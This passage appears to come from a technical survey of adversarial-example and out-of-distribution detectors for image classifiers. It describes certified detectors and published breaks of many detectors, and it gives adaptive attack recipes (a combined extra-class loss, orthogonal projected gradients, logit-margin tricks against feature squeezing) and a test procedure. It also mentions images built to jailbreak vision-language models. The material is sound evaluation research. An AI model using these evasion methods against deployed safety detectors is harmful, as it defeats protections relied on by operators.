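where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The lower end swaps the two inputs. Suppose a unit computes 2a − c, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and c between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest possible value is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 and its lowest is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The last layer gives an upper limit on how far each class's logit can exceed each of the others, and these limits cap the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In a classifier with ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the MSP can't exceed 1 / (1 + 9 · exp(−1)), or about 0.23. If the limit is 5, the cap rises to about 0.94, and the certificate is of little use.

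These limits are valid but often loose, because the method treats the inputs to each unit as independent. If two units always have the same value between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is 0, but the method allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width grows from layer to layer, so an ordinary network gets no useful certificate. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to lower these limits on a large collection of outlier photographs, a method they call Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD). GOOD₁₀₀ lowers the limit for every outlier, while GOOD₈₀ lowers it for the easiest 80% and trains only for low confidence on the unattacked images for the rest.

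The table gives the AUROC without an attack, the AUROC under a strong attack that raises the OOD scores, and the AUROC that the certificate guarantees. The CIFAR-10 classifiers had to detect CIFAR-100 images with an ε of 0.01, and the SVHN classifiers had to detect CIFAR-10 images with an ε of 0.03. In this test, ACET used the outlier photographs instead of noise.

| Classifier and training | Accuracy | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
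|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.5% | 95.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| SVHN, Outlier Exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| SVHN, ACET | 96.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0% |
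| SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀ | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The true worst case lies between the attacked and guaranteed figures. For GOOD₁₀₀ on SVHN, the two nearly coincide at about 98%. This is an excellent result, but the task is easy because house numbers look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles. GOOD₁₀₀ does much worse on CIFAR-10, where it guarantees an AUROC only slightly better than chance, and its AUROC without an attack is 14 points lower than that of ordinary training. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this drop to outlier photographs that show CIFAR-10 classes, because the network can't have low confidence on those without also becoming less confident on legitimate images.

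ACET did far better than GOOD under attack on CIFAR-10, but its true worst case could be anywhere between 0% and 74.5%. The lower limit is 0% only because the method could not prove a higher one. Attacks on OOD inputs can easily fail even when a high-confidence image lies nearby, because all the ReLUs in a layer may output zero, which leaves the attacker without a gradient. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 500 steps, several restarts and images made against other networks, but they warn that their attacked figures may still be too high. Meinke and colleagues later broke two published defences with better attacks.

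GOOD is almost as accurate as the same kind of network trained in the ordinary way. But Meinke and colleagues note that the certificates are useful only for fairly shallow networks. GOOD therefore reaches only about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with nearly 95% for the DenseNet in the feature-squeezing tests, and it doesn't scale to ImageNet.

#### Separating the certificate from the classifier

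Meinke and colleagues avoid this cost by certifying a separate network. Their detector, ProoD, trains a small discriminator to estimate the probability q(x) that an input is legitimate, using interval bounds on outliers. It then combines this estimate with the probabilities pᵢ(x) of an ordinary classifier:

final probability of class i = q(x) · pᵢ(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

The final probabilities are close to the classifier's own when q is near 1, and close to 1/K for every class when q is near 0. If there are ten classes and the certificate shows that q stays below 0.2 everywhere within ε of an OOD image, the final confidence in that region stays below 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, even if an attacker drives the classifier's own confidence to 1.

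The classifier can have any architecture, and Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary OOD detection. ProoD also solves the scaling problem because the discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, so q falls as activations grow far from the data.

The operator still has to balance the strength of the certificate against ordinary detection performance. The discriminator trains as if half of all inputs were OOD, which tends to make q low even for legitimate images. Adding a constant to the discriminator's output raises q but weakens the certificate.

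*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to certify existing classifiers without retraining them, using L2 distance. The system adds random noise to the input, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before classification. This shifts computation from training to use, since the system must process many noisy copies to certify one input.

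GOOD's and ProoD's certificates cover only OOD inputs. They don't limit the confidence of an adversarial example made from an in-distribution photograph, so an attacker can still alter a picture of a cat so that the classifier confidently labels it "dog". The certificates also apply only to the distance measure and ε used to compute them, and a small rotation can change many pixels by far more than ε without changing what the image shows. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested GOOD and ACET on outliers altered by affine transformations, such as rotation and scaling, and found both significantly vulnerable.

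## How other detection-only defences fared

Detectors that measure quite different things from softmax confidence and feature squeezing have failed in much the same way. Carlini and Wagner attacked all ten methods proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. They had to rebuild seven of the ten because the code wasn't public and they couldn't get it by asking.

### Ten detectors in four groups

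- Three train a network to recognise adversarial examples. One adds an "adversarial" class to the original classifier, one trains a separate network on the images, and one trains a network on the classifier's inner layers.
- Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses data along new directions, ordered by how much the data vary in each. One applies it to the pixels, one keeps only the first few components before classifying, and one applies it to the inner layers.
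- Two compare distributions. One tests whether two whole sets of images come from the same source. The other scores an image by how densely the training examples with the predicted label surround it in the last hidden layer.
- Two disturb the computation. One switches off random units in the network (dropout) and measures how much the predictions vary over 30 runs. The other blurs the image with a 3 × 3 average before classifying it.

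The blur and the second PCA method don't reject anything, so they are detectors only in a loose sense.

The table gives results against the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). Distances are averages, and the distance on MNIST without a defence is 2.05.

| Method | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 98.5% detected on MNIST | Always succeeds, distance 2.26 |
| Separate network | 98% detected on MNIST | Always succeeds, distance 2.31 |
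| Network on inner layers | 81% detected on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| PCA of pixels | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
| PCA before classifying | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers | First layer's test detects 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Comparison of image sets | Fails on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
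| Feature density | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Distance 3.81 on MNIST |
| Dropout | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% succeed, distance 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| 3 × 3 blur | Undoes 80% of low-confidence examples | Distance does not rise |

Several of these methods had done very well against weaker attacks. The network on inner layers detected 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA. The PCA of inner layers uses a cascade of tests, one for each convolutional layer, and rejects an image that fails any of them. Its designers had reported that the first test alone caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. But false positives accumulate across the tests, and at the rates Carlini and Wagner found, the full cascade rejected 92% of legitimate MNIST images and 98% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images.

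The density detector failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had higher density scores than the photographs they came from. By this measure, they were more typical of their class. The CW attack pushes an image's features towards those of the wrong class, and the detector checks only whether the features fit the predicted label, so it has no basis for flagging the image.

On MNIST, the density and dropout detectors forced the attacker to make changes that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector made the necessary change about five times larger, but the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

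#### Attackers without the detector's parameters

Hiding the parameters from the attacker made little difference. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, gave one half to the defender and let the attacker train a copy of the system on the other. Adversarial examples made for the attacker's copy fooled the defender's extra-class network 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3. The same procedure against a network with no defence also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distance of 5.1.

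An attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well against the density detector as one who knew everything. Adversarial examples built to beat the dropout defence fooled the second system 90% of the time, and 98% when the distance increased to 4.23. These examples already had to work on many random versions of one network, so it isn't surprising that they also worked on another.

### Why a principal-component detector worked only on MNIST

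Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed detectors specifically for adversarial images in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2017). The best known applies PCA to the pixels, because they had noticed that adversarial images have unusual weight on the last components, the directions in which ordinary images hardly vary.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST by computing the average absolute value of each of the 784 components for legitimate and adversarial digits. The early components matched, but the late ones differed greatly.

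The researchers traced the difference to the borders of MNIST images, where pixels are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 components consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack slightly changes the border along with the rest of the image, and any change to the zeros is easy to detect. CIFAR-10 photographs have no empty border, and the same measurement found no detectable difference between legitimate and adversarial images.

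The detector therefore relied on a property of the dataset that an attacker can easily avoid. Carlini and Wagner generated adversarial digits by changing only the first components, and the detector accepted them.

Restricting the attacker in this way might still have made the classifier harder to fool. The second PCA method tests this, because its classifier sees only the first components, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the rest. A small fully connected network that used 25 components was nearly three times harder to fool than the same network with all 784. But an undefended convolutional network was even harder to fool, and it was also more accurate. Putting the PCA step in front of a convolutional network did not make it more robust.

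### One optimisation for the classifier and the detector

An adaptive attacker has two goals, and CW is built for one. Carlini and Wagner solved this by treating "adversarial" as one more class. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector produces a number D that is positive when it rejects the image. They define a combined classifier G with N + 1 classes:

Gᵢ = Zᵢ for the original classes

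G_{N+1} = (D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N)

If an image has logits of 5, 2 and 1 and D is 0.4, the extra class gets a logit of 7, so the combined classifier predicts "adversarial". If D is −0.4, the extra class gets only 3, so the classifier predicts the first class, whose logit is 5. As long as the largest original logit is positive, the combined classifier predicts "adversarial" exactly when the detector rejects the image.

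The attacker runs the ordinary CW attack on G and targets a wrong class t among the first N. The attack succeeds only if t scores higher than every other class, including the extra one, so any solution fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack defeated the separate network every time and also defeated the network on inner layers.

G multiplies the largest logit by D + 1, which keeps the extra logit on the same scale as the others. Otherwise, the penalty for missing the target could vary over several orders of magnitude, and no single value of CW's balancing constant c would work throughout the search.

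#### When the first adaptive attack fails

The same construction did badly against dropout, which still detected 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detection score, which is computed from probabilities instead of logits and so has the scaling problem that G was meant to avoid. Without that diagnosis, the result could have been mistaken for evidence that the defence was robust.

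The attackers removed the detection score from the loss. The dropout defence looks for disagreement between random versions of the network, so they sampled a fixed set of versions and summed the CW penalty over them. If the wrong class wins clearly in every version, there is no disagreement to detect. This attack succeeded on 98% of images.

Feature squeezing also computes its score from probabilities, so the same substitution works against it. The attacker can require class t to lead by a logit margin κ on the original image and on every squeezed copy. If t has a probability of at least 1 − q on all of them, no squeezer can move more than q of the probability, so the joint score can't exceed 2q. A margin of 2 is enough to stay below the CIFAR-10 detector's threshold of 1.1402. The MNIST detector's threshold of 0.0029 requires a margin of about 9.

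Against the density detector, the attack used a separate penalty:

max(−log density(x′) − τ, 0)

This term falls to 0 and stops influencing the search once the image's density is high enough. The researchers set τ to the median for the training set, so a successful image looked more typical than half of the training images. They worked in two phases because each needed a different value of c. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the detector accepted it.

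### Combining weak detectors

Several detectors that each fail alone might succeed together if they catch different attacks. Warren He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three of the ten methods: the separate network, the network on inner layers and the density detector. Their combined system rejects an image if any of the three does.

The only change to the extra-class construction is that D becomes the largest of the three detectors' outputs, so it is negative only if all three accept the image. The average distance rose from 0.11 with no defence to 0.18 with all three detectors, but the changes to the images were still imperceptible.

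To find out why three detectors added so little, the researchers made adversarial examples against each one and tested them on the other two.

| Examples made against | Fool separate network | Fool network on inner layers | Fool density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Network on inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector adds almost nothing, because nearly every example that fools one of the networks also fools it. The two networks also miss many of the same examples. Of the examples made only against the inner-layer network, between 43% and 51% must fool all three detectors, even though the attack did not target the other two.

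Rejecting every input that any one of several detectors flags increases false positives. Three detectors that each reject 5% of legitimate images can together reject up to 15%, so an operator who wants to keep the total at 5% has to make each one less strict. The same trade-off applies to feature squeezing when it uses the largest of several squeezers' scores.

Combining detectors could still help if an image that fools one were likely to be caught by another. The density row comes closest to this, since its examples seldom fool the two networks. But the attacker can start from a stronger detector instead.

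### The re-tests of 2020 and 2021

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences and circumvented all of them, even though each had come with some form of adaptive evaluation.

Two of the thirteen were detectors whose designers had compared them with feature squeezing. *The Odds are Odd* describes a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift in a way typical of adversarial examples. Yu and colleagues' detector relies on the fact that ordinary photographs usually keep their label under random noise but lose it within a few steps of a deliberate attack. Yu and colleagues had shown that an adaptive attack defeats squeezing, and their own detector had resisted the adaptive attacks they designed for it. Other people's attacks then defeated it, which suggests that a designer's failure to break their own detector is weak evidence of its robustness, even after a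 real attempt.

Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning for each defence. That was before language models could write and debug attack code, so this tuning probably takes less work now.

#### Stopping the two goals from interfering

Many adaptive attacks minimise a weighted sum of a classifier loss and a detector loss. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) found that such attacks often over-optimise one loss and do worse on the other.

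Suppose an attacker wants to lower both the classifier loss and the detector loss on a two-pixel image. The classifier loss has gradient (1, 0) and the detector loss has gradient (−3, 1), so their sum is (−2, 1). Because the detector loss has the larger gradient, a step against the sum increases the first pixel, which raises the classifier loss.

The orthogonal attack removes the conflict. Writing ∇C and ∇D for the two gradients, it replaces the detector gradient with

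∇D − (∇D · ∇C / ‖∇C‖²) ∇C

In the example this is (−3, 1) + 3 · (1, 0) = (0, 1). A small step against it lowers the detector loss and leaves the classifier loss unchanged. Whenever the classifier doesn't give the image a label the attacker wants, the attack takes a step to fool the classifier. Otherwise it takes a step to fool the detector. In both cases it first removes the part of the gradient that affects the other goal.

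Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four recent detectors with this method. The attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0%, and the detectors flagged none of the adversarial examples.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors still use feature squeezing as a baseline, and many still rely mainly on static tests.

#### Prime rounding

The detector of Kaul and colleagues loosely resembles colour rounding. It scales each pixel value to a whole number and rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. A value of 0.38, for example, becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the image's nearest neighbours among the rounded images with its nearest neighbours among the network's features, and a small classifier uses six measures of the mismatch to decide whether to flag the image.

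On CIFAR-10, this detector was more than 95% accurate against 12 of 13 attacks. Squeezing's accuracy ranged from 50% to 88.5%, but the comparison did not favour it, because it used a single 2 × 2 median filter and a threshold set for 20% false positives instead of the usual 5%. The CW attack used κ = 0, which produces the examples that are easiest to detect.

The squeezing results also look unreliable. If half of the test images were legitimate, the published precision and recall on ImageNet imply that squeezing rejected about 14% of legitimate images in the test with one attack and 44% in the test with another. The false positive rate shouldn't depend on which attack produced the adversarial images.

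Kaul and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their own detector, which remained 84% to 90% accurate. The attacker knew the design but not the secret bits, and averaged over guesses of those bits, which is a fair model of a system with a secret key. The attack's loss function is a more serious problem, because it penalises the attacker for moving the image's features away from those of the original. The classifier computes its label from those features, so the attacker has to move them to change the label. A better attack would aim for features and rounded pixels that look normal for the wrong class, or simply lower the detector's output.

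The paper also offers proofs that adversarial examples create a detectable mismatch. The lower bound on this mismatch is positive only if the attack has opened a large enough gap between the image's nearer and farther neighbours in feature space, so an attacker who keeps that gap small makes the bound 0.

#### Statistics of the image

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detects adversarial images without using the classifier. It computes 51 statistics from each image, such as the share of its energy at high frequencies and the distribution of its edge directions, and trains a small model on them to separate adversarial images from clean ones. Accuracy was at least 97.8% when the model was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, and ranged from about 86% to 99.6% when it was tested on a different one.

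The detector also identified images designed to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests, with 86.8% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 16/255 and 98.2% when there was no limit.

None of these attacks tried to evade the detector. Yang and colleagues support the detector with a theorem stating that the shift in all 51 statistics is at least as large as the shift in two of them, high-frequency energy and the entropy of the gradients. This holds for any attack, but if an attack leaves those two unchanged, the guaranteed shift is 0. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that detection methods working directly on pixel values were among the easiest to defeat. The 51 statistics are more sophisticated than a PCA of the pixels, but an attacker can add them to the loss in the same way.

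#### A vision-language model with compressed images

Vision-language models split an image into many small pieces, called tokens, and some systems compress the input by discarding or merging most of them to save computation. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such systems. It alters an image in a way that is meant to leave the model's answer correct when it uses every token but make it wrong after compression. On the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, with pixel changes of at most 2/255, the attack preserved 96.3% of the full model's accuracy, while 22.1% of the cases that would otherwise have survived compression failed.

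The researchers ran three detectors on these images at a false positive rate of 5%. Feature squeezing caught 2.4%, fewer than the 5% that random rejection would catch. A distance-based detector caught 13.4%, and a new one that follows activations through the whole model caught 49.7%.

The 2.4% figure for squeezing is weak evidence of how a deployed detector would perform. Yan and colleagues computed the score by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, before and after squeezing, and a deployed detector doesn't have the correct answers. Ordinary squeezing could also exceed 2.4%, because a score based on correctness can miss a change from one wrong answer to another.

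The attack contains no term for any detector, so all three results are for a static attack. It was built to keep the full model's answers stable, which is probably why it also evades squeezing.

#### A detector tested only on adaptive attacks

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) moves an existing detector to a new classifier. Its final evaluation is a harder test because every attack targets the classifier and the detector together. The paper cites feature squeezing but doesn't compare with it.

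With changes of up to 8/255, the attacks reduced the classifiers' accuracy from 85% to 9%. The detector's average AUROC was 87.7%, which is high for an adaptive test, but its accuracy at its fixed threshold was only 70.8%. That figure doesn't separate missed attacks from rejected legitimate images.

The attacks were probably too weak. More steps within the same limit should make evasion easier, but the single-step FGSM attack lowered the AUROC to 83.6%, while 20 steps of PGD left it at 87.4% and a more elaborate 100-step attack left it at 91.2%. Every attack gave the classifier and the detector equal weight, so the extra steps may have increased the classifier's confidence in the wrong label instead of helping to evade the detector. Trying several weights, or using orthogonal gradients, would show how much of the 87.7% depends on the equal weighting.

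#### What automatic attacks leave out

AutoAttack runs four attacks on a classifier and chooses their settings without manual tuning. Kaul and colleagues report 97.9% accuracy against it, compared with 82.7% for squeezing. But AutoAttack was designed to measure how easily a classifier can be fooled. It never uses the detector's score, so it is a static attack on the detector, however strong it is against the classifier.

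### A test procedure

At the end of their study, Carlini and Wagner advised designers to use strong attacks, show that adaptive attacks fail, report both error rates, test on more than MNIST and publish their code. The following order of work combines this advice with the findings of later re-tests.

1. Define success before attacking anything. State the distance measure, the perturbation bound and what the attacker knows. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the image wrong and the detector accepts the same image.
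2. Set the threshold on held-out legitimate images, then measure the false positive rate on fresh ones. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. With 1,000 fresh images, the margin of error at that rate is about 0.6 percentage points.
3. Run strong static attacks, including PGD at several values of ε and CW at several values of κ, both targeted and untargeted. If the detector fails here, there is no need to go further.
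4. Find out what the detector is responding to. Repeat the test on a second, more complex dataset, and check whether the signal comes from something an attacker could leave alone, like the border of an MNIST digit.
5. Write a loss that is low only when both conditions in step 1 hold, using logits where possible. For a softmax detector, raising κ is enough. For feature squeezing, require the wrong class to lead on every squeezed copy. Approximate the gradient of any step that has none, and average over any randomness.
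6. Start some runs from the static examples and others from random points. Try several weights for the two goals, and then orthogonal gradients.
7. Test the attack itself. Success should not fall when it gets more steps or a larger ε, and should reach 100% when there is no limit on the change. Compare it with an attack that uses no gradients. If any of these checks fails, improve the attack and return to step 5.
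8. If the static attacks failed but the adaptive ones succeeded, repeat the adaptive attack without access to the detector's parameters. This shows how much protection secrecy adds.
9. Count an image as lost if any of the attacks succeeded on it, and report that total alongside the results for each attack.
10. Publish the code and the trained detector so that people with no stake in the result can attack it.

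## Checking a detection claim against what robust classifiers achieve

Attacking a detector properly takes skill and time, but a little arithmetic is enough to check whether a published detection rate is plausible. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every attack up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every attack up to ε/2.

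That classifier is far too slow to run, but we can compare its implied robustness with that of existing classifiers. Researchers have spent years making classifiers robust, mainly through adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Their best classifiers have held up under strong attacks. If a detection claim implies a classifier far more robust than any of these, the claim is probably wrong.

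### Counting errors with and without rejection

Take inputs x with correct labels y. The robust risk of a classifier f at distance ε is the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause a mistake:

R(f, ε) = share of inputs x for which some x̂ within ε of x has f(x̂) ≠ y

For a system g that can also reject inputs, the robust risk with detection is

R_det(g, ε) = share of inputs x for which g(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ within ε of x gets a wrong label from g

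Rejecting an input counts as an error if the input is unaltered, but not if it has been altered even slightly. A system that rejects everything therefore has a risk of 100%. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the risk.

Most papers on detectors report a false positive rate and a detection rate rather than a robust risk. Tramèr shows that the risk is at most the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks the detector misses, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. With 5% false positives, 15% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors, the risk is at most 25%, so the robust accuracy is at least 75%. It may be higher, because the sum can count the same image twice.

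### From a detector to a slow classifier

If g has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε, the following classifier has a robust risk of at most β at ε/2. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered:

1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a label, return that label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

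Suppose inputs are points on a line, with a class A input at 0 and a class B input at 10. The detector labels inputs below 2 as A and inputs above 8 as B, and rejects the rest. It is robust at a distance of 8, because an attacker who moves the class A input from 0 to 8 only gets it rejected. The new classifier should then be robust at a distance of 4. If the attacker moves the input from 0 to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only below 2, and correctly returns A. If the attacker moves it to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and can return either label.

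The general proof takes an input x on which g is robust at distance ε, and an altered input x̂ within ε/2 of it:

- If g accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If g rejects x̂, the search always finds an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x.
- The search may find a different accepted input, x′. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, or ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Since g is robust on x up to ε and accepts x′, it must label x′ correctly.

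The new classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the detector also fails. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least as high as the detector's.

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. A code that sends every bit three times has two valid messages, 000 and 111. It can detect two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, because the receiver picks the valid message nearest to what arrives. If the sender sends 000 and two flips turn it into 110, the receiver wrongly picks 111.

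The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of up to 4/255 allows up to nine levels for each, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to try. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted inputs. It could still help a tester. If it starts from an altered image and finds an accepted image with a wrong label, that image lies within ε of the original and fools both the classifier and the detector.

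Lower limits on the error of every possible classifier also carry over to detectors. If no classifier can have a robust risk below β at ε, no detector can have a robust risk with detection below β at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

### From a classifier to a slow detector

Conversely, a classifier with a robust risk of β at ε/2 can be turned into a detector whose robust risk with detection at ε is at most β. The detector runs the classifier on an input x̂ and searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂. If any of them gets a different label, the detector rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

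To see why, suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 on an input x. The classifier gives every input within that distance the same label, so the detector accepts x. Suppose an attacker then moves x to x̂, up to ε away. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier must give x̂ the same correct label as the midpoint. Tramèr states this theorem for any distance measure, but the proof needs a midpoint, which always exists for L2 and L∞.

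Allowing a model to reject inputs can double the distance at which it is robust. On MNIST, for example, no classifier can be robust at an L∞ distance of 0.5, because an attacker can turn every pixel of every digit the same grey. A detector can handle this attack by rejecting the grey image.

The drawback is that the detector rejects more legitimate inputs, because it accepts an unaltered image only if the classifier is robust around that image. Its accuracy on unaltered images therefore falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

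### A claim of 90% on CIFAR-10

Tramèr illustrates the check with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10: a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a classifier that can reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Most researchers would immediately doubt the first claim, because the best known classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255. The theorems show that they should doubt the second just as much, because either defence could be used to build the other if computing time is ignored.

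Classifiers have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests entries with AutoAttack. The best on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 and labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. RobustBench doesn't test CIFAR-10 at 4/255, but this classifier's accuracy at that perturbation size must lie between those two figures.

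The newer classifier's accuracy at 4/255 is probably in the upper half of that range. The classifier behind the 79% figure scored 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255, so its accuracy fell faster as the distance increased. If the newer classifier follows the same pattern, its accuracy at 4/255 is above the midpoint of 84%. A claim that a detector achieves 90% at 8/255 would then imply an improvement of at most six points, compared with eleven when Tramèr wrote. The claim would still deserve a careful test, but it would no longer imply a huge breakthrough.

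The record may be slightly too high. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set it in *MeanSparse* by modifying an existing classifier that scored 73.71%. Their method replaces feature values close to the average with the average. They acknowledge that this hides some of the gradient from an attacker, and that attacks adapted to the method reduce the accuracy slightly.

The fairest comparison is with classifiers trained on similar data, because building the slow classifier requires no data beyond what the detector used. Amini and colleagues modified a classifier that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had trained on 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). For a detector trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the older 79% figure may be the better standard.

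### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The table lists some of these detectors and the lowest robust accuracy consistent with their published results.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the distance |
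|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |

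Most of these papers tested only static attacks, which explains much of the excess. But Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks. On MNIST, they reported missing at most 5% of attacks, with at most 20% false positives, at an L2 distance of 8.9. Their attack was evidently far from the worst case, because 8.9 is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. At that distance, an attacker could often just substitute a real image of a different digit.

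The most extreme detection claims still imply more robustness than newer classifiers achieve. The Mahalanobis result implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 on CIFAR-10, while the current record is 75% at the easier distance of 8/255. The result from *Early Methods* implies 76% at 5/255 on ImageNet, where the record that Bunzel lists is 62% at 4/255.

The check can't establish that a detector works, because a false claim passes if it is modest enough. *The Odds are Odd* passed it, and Yu and colleagues' detector exceeded the best classifier by only two points, but later attacks broke both.

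#### Certified detectors

Weak attacks can't inflate the figures for certified defences. The best certified classifier that Tramèr found for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The best certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. In both cases, the detector's accuracy was within two points of the classifier's at half the distance, as the theorems would suggest.

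This comparison covers only one pair of defences. The theorems are also less informative here, because extra computation can clearly improve a certificate. With unlimited time, one could check every image within ε. Still, the match suggests that the factor of two describes what real systems can achieve.

### What the check finds for feature squeezing

The table's figures for feature squeezing appear to imply an ImageNet classifier 13 points better than the best one known. Xu and colleagues' published results support a weaker claim. Their ImageNet classifier mislabelled 31.6% of unaltered images, and their detector had a false positive rate of 8.3%. The detector caught every example from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attack targeted the least likely class, and those examples were an average distance of 1.03 from the original images. The two error rates add up to 39.9%,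 which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 60%.

But a worst-case attacker could use DeepFool, which needed an average distance of only 0.73. DeepFool fooled the classifier on 89% of the images it had labelled correctly, and the detector missed 21% of those successes. That miss rate lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 39%, and the two rates together mean that the actual accuracy can't be higher than about 55%. With DeepFool included, the published results no longer imply a classifier clearly better than the existing 54%.

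On MNIST, Xu and colleagues reported an adaptive attack that succeeded on 1% of digits when they clipped the changes to 0.3. The detector rejected 4.0% of legitimate digits, and the classifier mislabelled 0.6%. Adding these rates gives a risk of at most 5.6%, most of it from rejecting legitimate digits, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 94.4%.

The implied classifier's robust accuracy of 94.4% at a distance of 0.15 wouldn't be surprising, because the adversarially trained classifier that Tramèr uses for MNIST has about 94% at 0.25. Its accuracy at the smaller distance can only be the same or higher. The squeezing result passes the check, but clipping attacks after they have been generated is still a weak way to test a detector.

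A detector can certainly be this accurate. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues measured 96% at 0.3 on MNIST under a collection of strong adaptive attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). Unlike Xu and colleagues, they started from an adversarially trained classifier.

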